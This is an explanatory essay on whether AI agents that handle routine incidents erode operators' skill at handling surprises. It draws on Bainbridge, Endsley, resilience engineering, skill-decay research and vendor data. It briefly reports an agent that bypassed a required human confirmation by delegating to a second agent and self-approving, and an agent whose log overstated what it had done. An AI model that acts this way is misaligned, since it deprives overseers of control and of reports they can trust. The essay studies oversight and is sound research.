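# How AI agents that take over everyday adjustments affect operators' capacity to handle surprises

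## What is everyday adjustment work, and what changes when AI agents do it?

An everyday adjustment is a small departure from plan or procedure that keeps work going when conditions aren't what the plan or procedure assumed. For example, a nurse gives a medicine late because the patient is still in the scanner, or a software engineer restarts a server by hand because the script that should do it hangs. Nurses and software engineers who do this work are operators, as are pilots and control-room engineers, because they are responsible for keeping a system running.

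Operators have always made such adjustments, mostly without recording them. AI agents now make some of them too. These agents are systems built on language models that use tools to carry out several steps towards a goal, without a person directing each step. The worry is that operators who stop making small adjustments will be worse at making large ones when something happens that nobody planned for. Most of the terms used to discuss this worry come from resilience engineering, the study of how systems keep working when events go beyond what their designers anticipated.

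### Work as planned and work as done

In the patient safety white paper *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) distinguish "work-as-imagined" from "work-as-done". Work-as-imagined is what should happen under normal conditions, while work-as-done is what people actually do with the staff, time and information they have that day.

They argue that procedures can never fully match the work, because people only partly understand how a large hospital functions, a full description needs enormous detail, and the hospital changes before anyone completes it. Following instructions also takes time away from the work itself. A guideline on headache or asthma can run to fifty pages, and a clinician who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left for care. Some publicly funded health systems have over 2,000 policies technically in force.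 Rankin, Lundberg and Woltjer's *A Framework for Learning from Adaptive Performance* describes how air traffic controllers, fire chiefs and control-room operators also "fill in the gaps" when events don't match the textbook.

The size of the gap varies by industry. Hollnagel and colleagues think it is small in aviation, mining and manufacturing, where work is well specified and can often stop when conditions turn bad. An emergency department can't postpone its patients the way an airline can cancel a flight. Large online services seem closer to hospitals than to airlines. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), the report of a workshop held by Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, estimates that without engineers' continuous effort most such platforms would stop within weeks, and all within a year. The estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, and it comes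 from a workshop where each technical team presented a breakdown in its own systems.

Resilience engineers see adjustments as the normal source of both success and failure. According to Hollnagel (2017), adjustments are always approximate because time and resources are short. They are usually good enough, but occasionally several combine to cause a failure. Analysts using his functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) therefore map work as a set of linked activities and examine how ordinary variation in each could add up to an accident even though no single part has failed.

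Leveson (2020) disputes this framing in *Safety III*, objecting that Hollnagel's description of conventional safety engineering bears little or no resemblance to what engineers have done for at least 70 years. That objection concerns the history of the profession, but the argument about AI agents depends only on the narrower observation that plans leave gaps and somebody fills them.

Until recently, the one making these adjustments was almost by definition a person. Hollnagel and colleagues wrote in 2015 that technology can run by itself only while its environment is completely specified, and that people have to handle the rest. When Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that designers leave the operator whatever they cannot think how to automate, that included small improvisations. An AI agent that reads an unfamiliar error message and tries something does not fit this division. *Exploring Systems-Thinking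 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied FRAM to an AI coding agent at a generic AI company and had to override the method's assumption that technology varies little in what it does. The paper suggests that FRAM may need an extension for components that are neither conventional machinery nor human.

### Adaptive capacity, and where it runs out

Operators might lose what David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, calls adaptive capacity. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) defines it as the potential to adjust patterns of activity to handle future changes in events, opportunities and disruptions. Because this potential has to exist before anyone needs it, a long quiet period is weak evidence of how much operators have. For Woods, people who carry on with the plan are also adapting, provided they keep checking whether the plan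 still fits.

Adaptive capacity is limited because resources are limited. Saturation is the point at which a person, team or machine has used up its range of responses. If four of a team's six engineers are already busy with one outage, the team is much closer to saturation than you would think from its staffing list. Woods, in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), calls a system brittle if its performance collapses past this point. He uses "graceful extensibility" for the opposite, the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds the system's limits by bringing in new resources, relationships and priorities.

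A hospital's computer failure shows staff working within their usual range and then stretching beyond it. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) describes a large urban medical centre that lost virtually all its IT for 67 hours. Staff first drew on their existing reserves by putting off elective procedures and trying to discharge recovering patients sooner. The early discharges soon stalled because test results were running four to six hours late and doctors were reluctant to discharge anyone whose results were still pending. So staff went beyond their usual range. They tracked patients with pre-printed armbands reserved for mass-casualty events, and had finance staff, who could no longer send bills, carry orders and results around the building. As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed.

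### Routine disturbances and surprises

A routine disturbance is a problem that existing plans, procedures or automation already cover. A surprise is an event that they do not cover. Woods notes that frequency alone does not separate the two. Hurricanes were frequent where this hospital stood, and its staff had rehearsed for them. A rare event can be routine in this sense if a good plan covers it.

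Surprises also differ in depth. Wears and Webb, following Lanir, distinguish "situational" surprises, which people can explain with what they already believe, from "fundamental" ones, which refute a belief about how things work. The hospital had both. The first was situational: a network component failed, which was easy to understand and resembled a failure 13 years before. Then the system would not restart, because an abandoned project had changed the permissions on the start-up files years earlier, and nobody in the IT department could correct them. This second surprise was fundamental because it refuted the staff's belief that they understood their own system.

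It took roughly 36 hours to understand the situation fully, and this delay seems to me to make the distinction awkward for anyone who wants to hand routine trouble to a machine.

A surprise often looks like a routine disturbance at first. In one of the SNAFUcatchers' cases, engineers set out to build a single test server, and a default setting pushed the same software upgrade to several hundred machines, where the new version failed to start. Each step was ordinary, but the outcome was a surprise because of a mistaken belief that installing one server could not affect the others. People often can't reliably tell a surprise from a routine disturbance until afterwards.

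### What operators stand to lose

The argument that agents weaken operators names three things at risk: expertise, slack and practised judgment.

Expertise here means knowing how a particular system behaves and fails. The SNAFUcatchers point out that engineers never see running software directly. They infer what it is doing from screens, using a mental model that is always incomplete and takes continual effort to keep current as the system changes. Operators can lose a skill through lack of use, which is called skill decay. Newcomers can fail to acquire it because a machine does the work that would have taught them, which is called never-skilling. Both problems show up in unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without automation or AI, but they may not show up while the agent is working.

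Slack is time, staff, attention or equipment that isn't committed to current work, so it is available when demand jumps. Agents should give operators more slack by taking over some of their work. But operators may not keep it, because Woods observes that leaders tend to use improvements to make systems do more, faster.

Judgment is harder to define. It includes noticing that a plan no longer fits and deciding what to give up. As the faulty upgrade spread in ten-minute steps, the engineers had to decide how many machines they could accept losing while they looked for the cause. There is no procedure for deciding that, and the argument for daily practice is that people get better at such decisions by making similar, smaller ones.

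### What agents do in live operations

Agents already do much of this work in software operations. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent at Google that receives production alerts before any person does. (SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the job of keeping online services running.) The agent runs several investigations in parallel, picks a remedy, and waits to see whether the alert clears. It acts alone on minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its permitted bounds, it passes the incident to a person with a record of what it has tried. It has run on thousands of incidents.

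The aim is for agents to fix routine, predictable incidents while engineers concentrate on novel ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also reject the worry about lost skill outright. They call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual intervention skills artificially, and want engineers to design the limits within which agents act. But in their design, a person still has to handle the cases that the agent cannot explain. The disagreement is about what that person needs to be able to do and how often such cases will continue to arise.

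Microsoft has published larger numbers. When it released its Azure SRE Agent to customers in March 2026, it reported more than 1,300 agents in use across its own services. By August, according to *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), the agent covered over 3,000 internal services and had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention. These figures come from Microsoft posts that advertise the product, and "up to 50%" is a maximum, not an average. The claims about saved labour are also hard to reconcile. The March post reports over 20,000 engineering hours saved every month, while *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) reports just over 50,000 developer hours saved in nine months. Still, if the agent resolved even a tenth of the 1.5 million incidents on its own, engineers had 150,000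 fewer to resolve.

AbdulAziz also quotes a Microsoft engineer who says the agent helps with quota requests, which staff used to handle manually. In harder cases, the agent has often already explored the possible causes, so the engineer continues the investigation from there instead of spending hours in the logs. This saves time, but the engineer would have spent those hours looking around inside the system.

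Amazon's cloud division, AWS, released a comparable agent on 31 March 2026, describing it as able to run "without constant human oversight". AWS reports that across nine Amazon Ads teams in April and May, an average of 86% of tickets received an automated analysis of the root cause. The figure covers only diagnosis, but the teams had begun to experiment with agents that also ship fixes. Applied Data Finance, an American consumer lender, used to have several engineers watching its disaster-recovery drills. Now one engineer starts the drill with a click, and the agent checks each stage. At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft extended its agent to systems running on Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog.

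### An on-call team, before and after

In this made-up example, six engineers share on-call duty for an online service. They face 120 incidents a year, three of which are surprises, and a single engineer handles each one. The company then brings in an agent that closes 108 of the routine incidents. That is 90% of all incidents, well above Microsoft's "up to 50%", so the middle column shows the same team with an agent that closes half.

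| | No agent | Agent closes 60 | Agent closes 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents reaching the engineers each year | 120 | 60 | 12 |
| Incidents per engineer each year | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Surprises each year | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Surprises as a share of what engineers see | 2.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Routine incidents per engineer for each surprise | 39 | 19 | 3 |

With the agent in place, the service still has three surprises a year, and each engineer still faces one every two years on average. But surprises used to be one in forty of the incidents engineers handled and are now one in four, so engineers handle far fewer incidents, but the work is harder on average.

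The example makes two generous assumptions. The first is that the agent never mistakes a surprise for a routine incident, though the hospital's staff could not have guaranteed that they would recognize their own outage as a surprise. The second is that the number of surprises stays at three, though a capable agent might resolve some of them and a faulty one might cause new ones. Under these assumptions, an engineer who once handled 39 routine incidents for every surprise now handles three routine incidents for every surprise.

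## What did Bainbridge argue, and what is different when the automation improvises?

An engineer who handles three routine incidents for every surprise gets less practice than one who handles 39 for every surprise. Whether that matters depends on how people learn to step in and how they keep that ability. Much of the writing on this goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. She wrote about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that automating more of a process can make the remaining people both more important and less able to do their part.

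### The 1983 argument

Bainbridge starts by arguing that designers of control systems tend to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate what they can specify and leave the operator the rest. They don't choose these remaining tasks to suit people's abilities, and they may give little thought to helping the operator do them. The operator mainly has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge gives no figures for her empirical claims about how designers behave.

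Her claim about manual skill is better supported. Studies of process operators had found that experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills also fade without use, especially the fine judgment of how much to adjust and when. She therefore infers that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. When such operators take over and get an odd reading, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged their last action.

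Bainbridge makes two more empirical claims, both about operators' knowledge of the process. The first is that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, which is why it's hard to recall a school subject you haven't thought about since the exam. The second is that people develop this kind of knowledge only when they use it and find out whether it worked, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators need this knowledge to devise a new strategy in an unusual situation, so those who only monitor the machine won't have enough of it when they need it.

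The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated systems "are riding on their skills", and that later generations won't have those skills. The veterans risk skill decay, but their successors may never acquire the skills at all (never-skilling). If she is right, a plant could run well until the veterans leave, and only then would the loss of skill show.

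Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. According to Bainbridge's earlier work, operators keep a set of predictions and decisions about the process in their heads, rather than raw readings. This takes time to build, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system hasn't had that time, and so acts on minimal information.

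Bainbridge relies on vigilance experiments published in 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring therefore has to be left to alarms, and somebody has to notice if the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

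In the last step of her argument, which is mostly logic, Bainbridge concludes that an operator who monitors the computer has "an impossible task". If designers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person can, using more factors and more precise criteria. So nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for those decisions, it's unclear why anyone should side with the operator when the two disagree.

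Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload. If automation has instead left them with less skill and more to do, the systems that fail least may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge doesn't say how fast diagnostic knowledge fades or how much practice preserves it, so we can't use her paper to judge whether three routine incidents per surprise is too few. She also cites a result that partly goes against her argument. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots on autopilot reported planning in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but they reported more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

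### From fixed automation to agents that adjust

In the automated plants Bainbridge described, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work. Operators are most at risk of falling out of practice in plants where almost nothing goes wrong.

AI agents remove this exception. Google's AI Operator receives alerts before any engineer does, so frequent alarms no longer give engineers regular practice. Fixed automation took over the regular work and left everyday adjustments to people, but an agent takes over those too.

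Some recent writing on AI still describes the older division of work. In 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”*, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University warn that "mechanising routine tasks and leaving exception-handling to the human user" deprives people of routine chances to practise their judgment. An agent also handles many of the exceptions.

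Scripts have made small adjustments for decades without improvising. Cloud services, for example, add servers automatically when traffic rises. Someone had to understand a problem before writing a script for it, so each automated adjustment began as human practice. An agent, however, can deal with a fault that no engineer at the company has ever looked at.

### Which premises change

Bainbridge's claim about designers fits agents worst. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do or every way it might fail. As well as the tasks that a designer couldn't specify, operators now have to handle the incidents that the agent tried and failed to solve and anything it isn't permitted to do.

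Automation that improvises is arguably worse for operators. A plant in 1983 might run itself normally but need people for start-up, and its managers could train people for that. But the incidents an agent can't handle may change whenever the company installs a new model, and nobody knows exactly which ones they are until they happen.

Bainbridge's claims about human memory don't depend on the machine, so agents don't make them any more or less true. But agents do give operators fewer chances to use their knowledge. Her claim about physical skill matters little to on-call engineers, because typing a command doesn't require precise timing.

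Bainbridge's point about successors matters more. Some Anthropic employees worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and critique code. Co-founder Jack Clark says the company now hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", as The Decoder's *Returns on intuition* reports. If many companies did this and cut junior posts, they would be relying on intuition people built up before agents, much as the first automated plants relied on former manual operators. But an interview about one company's hiring doesn't show that the supply of experienced people is running out.

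Agents could weaken the claim that operators need time to build a picture of the current state. Google's agent hands over a record of what it tried, and an engineer can ask an agent what changed in the past hour, which wasn't possible with a valve controller. But the agent has also been changing the system, so there is more to understand. The incident manager J. Paul Reed, in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, describes engineers who join an incident after automation has already masked the problem or tried to fix it. They have to work out both what went wrong and what the automation did.

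Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, draws a similar lesson from re-analysing 18 aviation incidents and accidents. One automated system can hide another's misbehaviour, so people who monitor automation that monitors other automation need new ways to see what is happening. Operators who oversee an agent that supervises automatic scaling are in this position.

The half-hour limit on attention applies to displays where little happens. A working agent, by contrast, often produces more text than its supervisor can read and keeps asking for permission. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. So the experiments on quiet displays don't apply directly to supervising agents, though the operator may become inattentive in both cases.

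Even a careful operator can lose the chance to check. In one story Reed collected from other incident specialists, a developer told a coding agent to confirm with them before changing a phrase. The agent passed the job to a second agent and then approved the result on the developer's behalf.

### Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence

Forty years after Bainbridge, the engineer Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, applied the same analysis to machine learning. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, holds that the old problems carry over, including deskilling and the loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. She adds five ironies of AI:

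1. AI is still not very intelligent. It copes badly with novel situations, partly because it lacks a model of cause and effect.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive AI is, the less people understand it. Its learned behaviour follows no visible rules, and it can change after people have got used to it.
3. The more capable AI is, the worse people compensate for its weaknesses. People look harder when they know they have lost track, but they often don't know. Across 37 studies, people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it.
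4. The more intelligent AI is, the harder it is to find its limits and biases and to decide when to use it. People also tend to start from its recommendation and look for evidence that agrees.
5. The more naturally AI communicates, the less people can tell how far to trust it. Fluent text hides the cues they would otherwise use, such as where information came from and whether sources conflict.

The claim that AI isn't very intelligent is out of date. In 2023, Endsley described ChatGPT as able only to rephrase the information in its database and predict the next word. Agents now investigate faults for which nobody wrote a script, and often fix them.

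The other four ironies still apply, because each is supposed to get worse as AI gets better. They resemble what Endsley calls the automation conundrum, in which more reliable automation makes its overseers less likely to know what they need to and be able to take over. But better automation also makes takeovers rarer, and she doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

Much of her evidence comes from cockpits, cars and older decision aids, and she says that relatively little research had examined how AI affects the way people learn and maintain skills. She calls herself "a cautious optimist" about AI in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, and says that the problems matter little for film recommendations but a great deal for safety-critical work.

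### Whether explanations help

The best reason to think Bainbridge's argument is weaker for agents is that an agent can explain what it did. She thought operators who disagreed with a computer had to be able to trace its decisions, so the computer had to use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. An agent describes its steps in ordinary language and answers follow-up questions.

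Endsley recommends explanations too, but warns that people who must decide in real time may have no time to read them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites work in which explanations improved people's decisions, but also warnings that people can misinterpret them.

Experiments with agents are not very encouraging so far. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user and lists its steps. In one session, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held two.

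The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

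Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a coding agent that sometimes made a plausible mistake. The code still passed the automatic checks, but the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality. Participants could question the agent, read the code and run their own tests. They fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

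Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's view that people who monitor work need to know how to do it, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Attention also lapsed quickly. Participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. These were short exercises with planted errors, and people might check more carefully during a live incident.

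Operators might also be unable to check the AI's work. In another of Reed's stories, engineers in the middle of an incident asked an AI to translate code into Go, a programming language they barely knew. They struggled to review the translated code, and it caused a second incident. Reed guesses that this made the whole episode two to three times longer.

Seeing the machine's answer can also worsen a person's judgment. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions. The AI had answered 76 of them wrongly, and people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers.

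The form of an AI's explanation may matter. Woods reports a study where AI explanations did not improve how well people and AI performed together. But Reed, describing research on nurses that Woods worked on, says results were better when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation. An agent that reports what it found and leaves the diagnosis to the engineer may therefore do less harm than one that gives a diagnosis itself.

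Bainbridge also speculated that operators may learn little from a display that takes little thought to understand, because people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means. By the same reasoning, an accurate, easy-to-follow explanation from an agent could help an engineer through the current incident by describing what state the system is in, but it wouldn't replace the practice that prepares them for the next one.

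### The ironies of human factors

Bainbridge's paper belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people and machines fit together at work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply her method to the field itself. They define an irony as a solution that makes its problem bigger, and they find ironies in all of the field's usual remedies: training, procedures, design and automation. They argue that each remedy treats human variability as a fault to control, although systems work only because people vary what they do.

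One of their examples comes from heart surgery. New patient-monitoring equipment was meant to help anaesthetic teams, but it created more adjusting because they had to go through an elaborate set-up before each operation to see rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen.

This criticism applies more to Bainbridge's remedies than to her premises. She suggested hands-on control in each shift or simulator practice, which still treats the operator as a backup that the company has to maintain. Hollnagel and Dekker object to this "Worker-as-Imagined", who is mostly compliant but creative when necessary. Yet Bainbridge had made nearly the same complaint when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker also don't dispute her premise that knowledge fades without use.

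Their own account of automation only partly fits agents. They object that a conventional machine accepts only the inputs its designer defined, which forces its user to behave like a machine too. This objection is much weaker for an agent, which accepts any sentence, except where the user can only approve or refuse.

They object to what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that you can put a machine into a system and get only the effects you intended. They think it generally fails when the parts of a system interact. That objection still applies. Even an agent that resolves an incident exactly as well as an engineer would is not an equal replacement, because the engineer might also have learned something from it.

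## Does handling routine trouble build the skill that surprises demand?

The argument that agents erode skill holds only if handling routine trouble builds, or at least preserves, the ability to handle trouble that nobody planned for. If whatever an engineer learns from resolving a routine incident is useless in a surprise, an agent that closes routine incidents does operators little harm. Most of the evidence on this question comes from research on learning, memory and training rather than from control rooms or on-call teams, so applying it to operators takes some guesswork.

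### How routine trouble could teach

Bainbridge held that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes how this efficiency develops. Beginners work through a problem in slow, effortful steps, and with practice they come to remember the answer instead. A child adds two and two on her fingers until she remembers that the answer is four. Similarly, an engineer who has traced many failed uploads to a full disk will check the disk first. Remembering the likely cause leaves the engineer more attention for whatever is new in a surprise.

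People also learn by finding out that they were wrong. Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, start from the theory that people act on a mental model of what they are working on. Someone who knows how paper travels through a photocopier can clear a jam, and if their model is wrong, they learn where from their errors. This presumably works best when the person has committed to a diagnosis. An engineer who reads an agent's correct diagnosis learns the cause of the incident but not whether they would have found it themselves.

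Knowing familiar patterns can help even with a case that nobody has seen before. Hatano and Inagaki (1984), in *Two Courses of Expertise*, report that experienced readers of Japanese can quickly infer the meaning of an unfamiliar compound word from its characters. A surprise in a computer system can also be a new combination of familiar faults.

Varied practice also affects learning. In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, which Keith and Frese describe, people practised three movement tasks, either in blocks of the same task or in random order. The blocked group did better during practice, but the random-order group did better on a later test, particularly when the test mixed the tasks. On-call work is closer to the random-order condition because incidents arrive in no set order. The experiment also suggests that how smoothly people's work is going is a poor measure of how much they are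 learning.

### Routine and adaptive experts

Hatano and Inagaki, who studied how children and adults become skilled, distinguish two kinds of expert. Routine experts carry out a procedure quickly, accurately and automatically, but their skill is useful only while the materials and conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also perform the procedure well, and they understand why it works, so they can judge whether a variation is sensible, change the procedure when conditions change, and sometimes invent a new one.

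Their example of an adaptive expert is an experienced farmer. Plants differ and the weather changes from year to year, so the farmer has to keep modifying what he does, and he sees how the crop turns out. Eventually he can cope with unusual weather or a plant disease and advise less experienced farmers. By contrast, an amateur gardener who grows Saint Paulias in a greenhouse that controls temperature and humidity automatically can follow the instructions successfully for years without ever learning what conditions the flowers need.

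According to Hatano and Inagaki, people can start to build this understanding once a skill has become automatic, because they then have attention to spare for asking why each step is necessary. They also need data about how results change when their actions or the conditions change, and at least a rough idea of how the thing works, since otherwise they can't tell which of countless possible variables to watch.

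Modern technology tends to reduce what Hatano and Inagaki call "built-in randomness", and they suspect that this gives people fewer chances to acquire understanding. An agent in an on-call team has a similar effect. The online service is as unpredictable as before, but the agent handles most of the variation, so the engineers see less of it.

Variation alone isn't enough. Hatano and Inagaki think people experiment more when little depends on the result, and stick to the conventional method when rewards are at stake because it feels safest. In one of their studies, students translated a letter from English into Japanese. Those who expected to be evaluated looked up more words and took longer, but did less to work out the parts that required inference. The surrounding culture should matter too, because people who have to explain their choices learn more about why a procedure works than people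 whose colleagues mainly value promptness.

These two conditions count against the idea that live incidents teach engineers to handle surprises. When a service is broken and customers are waiting, an engineer is under pressure to apply the usual fix and move on. On-call work offers plenty of variation but little freedom to experiment, so it may have been turning many engineers into routine experts long before agents arrived.

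Hatano and Inagaki describe their account of what separates routine experts from adaptive ones as speculation. The evidence has improved less than you might expect in the four decades since. Pelgrim, Hissink and colleagues (2022) analysed nine reviews of the field in *Professionals’ adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in educational and workplace settings*, and note that researchers have not tested most of the advice on how education can develop adaptive expertise. No one knows, either, how novel a situation has to be before even an adaptive expert can't handle it.

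### Do repetitive fixes teach only repetitive fixing?

The distinction between routine and adaptive experts is a good reason to doubt the erosion argument. An engineer who restarts the same stuck server forty times becomes quick at restarting that server. If that's all they learn, they lose little and save time when an agent takes over the job.

Studies of the abacus show how narrow the benefits of practice can be. Hatano and Inagaki describe grand experts who, after thousands of hours of practice, do mental arithmetic on an imagined abacus and can repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards. Yet their memory for letters or names of fruit is ordinary, at about seven items. Abacus lessons made third graders faster and more accurate at written sums, because both tasks use the same number facts, but didn't improve their understanding of why carrying and borrowing work.

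Repeating routine fixes might even make operators worse at handling surprises. *Adaptive Expertise in Continuing Pharmacy Professional Development* warns of "cognitive entrenchment", in which people misapply old strategies to new situations. After restarting forty stuck servers, an engineer may restart the next one without considering that the cause might be different.

Agents are also most likely to succeed with standard incidents, from which engineers learn the least, and to leave engineers with the unusual ones. In the made-up on-call team, the agent took over 36 of every 39 routine incidents. If those 36 were near-copies of one another, the engineers lost far less than that share of their useful practice. They might even learn more than before if they spend the saved hours studying the harder cases.

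This objection seems right about some of the work. Microsoft's engineers no longer handle certain quota requests by hand, and it's hard to see how approving another quota would have prepared them for an outage. But routine incidents can differ from one another. A database may slow down every few days for a different reason each time, even if the manual covers every one. An engineer who has to work out which reason applies is practising diagnosis, even if the repair takes a minute.

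The best evidence that this sort of practice carries over to new problems is Keith and Frese's meta-analysis of 24 studies of error management training, with 2,183 participants. Trainees, most of whom were learning software, received only basic information and explored difficult tasks on their own. Trainers told them to expect errors and learn from them. Comparison groups either followed step-by-step instructions or explored without encouragement to make errors.

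On average, trainees given error management training performed better by 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage was larger, at 0.56, on tasks they did after the training had ended. It was largest, at 0.80, when these later tasks differed in structure from those in the training, so that trainees had to adapt what they had learned. If this applies to incidents, working through trouble on their own helps operators most with the problems that least resemble the ones they practised on.

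Still, these studies compared ways of training people over a short period. They didn't compare engineers who handled many routine incidents with engineers who handled few. The results also vary a lot. In one study of an electronic search task, the group with step-by-step instructions did better by about 0.75 standard deviations, and in a decision-making study, the group told to avoid errors did better by 0.50. *Investigating the Impact of Training on Transfer*, which reports meta-analyses of training for complex technical tasks, found no benefit from exploratory learning and a small to moderate benefit from preventing errors.

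Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. Keith and Frese point out that people can learn from errors only if they can detect them, so the task has to show clearly what went wrong. Live incidents provide only some of this feedback. Engineers can see whether the alert clears, but a restart can clear it without revealing the cause. An engineer who stops there may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

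Even purely repetitive work may help operators handle surprises. *Combining adaptive expertise and (critically) reflective practice* describes a theory by Schwartz, Bransford and Sears in which adaptive experts balance efficiency against innovation, and need both fluency in ordinary procedures and the ability to depart from them. Pelgrim and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues, who think adaptability is so central to expertise that it doesn't need a separate name. During a surprise, an engineer who can undo a software release without thinking about the commands can concentrate on whether to undo it. But *Some Kind of Magic?*, a 2025 study of ultrasound-guided vascular access in children, notes that researchers understand little about how routine and adaptive expertise depend on each other in real clinical work.

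Routine trouble probably builds useful skill when the operator has to find the cause, and much less of it when the operator only applies a known fix. A total such as Microsoft's 1.5 million incidents doesn't show how many of each kind an agent has taken over.

### How fast unused skill fades

If an agent takes over the diagnosis, how quickly operators lose the skill depends on the kind of skill and whether they still use it occasionally.

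The best-known meta-analysis of skill decay is by Arthur and colleagues, who in 1998 combined 189 data points from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises their results. People lost almost nothing within a day of training. After more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by about 1.3 or 1.4 standard deviations (Tatel gives both figures). A drop of that size would put an average trainee below roughly nine in ten people who had just finished the course. But the estimate for gaps of more than a year comes from only three data points, and about half of all the data came from gaps of a week or less.

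Arthur and colleagues found that performance declined more on cognitive tasks, which require problem-solving and decision-making, than on physical tasks, which require strength and coordination. The average losses were 1.15 and 0.75 standard deviations. Wang's later meta-analysis of skills relevant to workplaces, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller overall loss of 0.38 across 111 results, and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of disuse. Cognitive tasks also fared worse in Wang's data. Tatel reports that performance fell by 0.35 on tasks with high cognitive and low physical demands, and rose by 0.23 on tasks with the opposite profile.

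| Meta-analysis | Mainly cognitive tasks | Mainly physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues (1998) | −1.15 | −0.75 |
| Wang | −0.35 | +0.23 |

*Average change after a period without practice, in standard deviations.*

This is bad news for on-call engineers, whose work is almost entirely cognitive. But the cognitive tasks in these studies included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with diagnosing a failing database. People forget arbitrary material easily because it isn't connected to anything else they know.

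*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the newest meta-analysis and a later version of Tatel's, combines 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement, such as surgical procedures, sports and weapons handling. It doesn't cover purely cognitive work. People who stopped practising lost about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.06 of speed a month. They had lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Tatel calculates that someone at the 90th percentile in accuracy after training would fall to around the 61st within nine to twelve months.

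Six and a half months is an unreliable estimate of how long it takes an engineer to lose half their diagnostic skill. If cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, the estimate is too long. But Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory tasks, and that complex skills generally held up better than simple ones. Most people in these studies had also only recently learned the skill, unlike engineers with years of experience.

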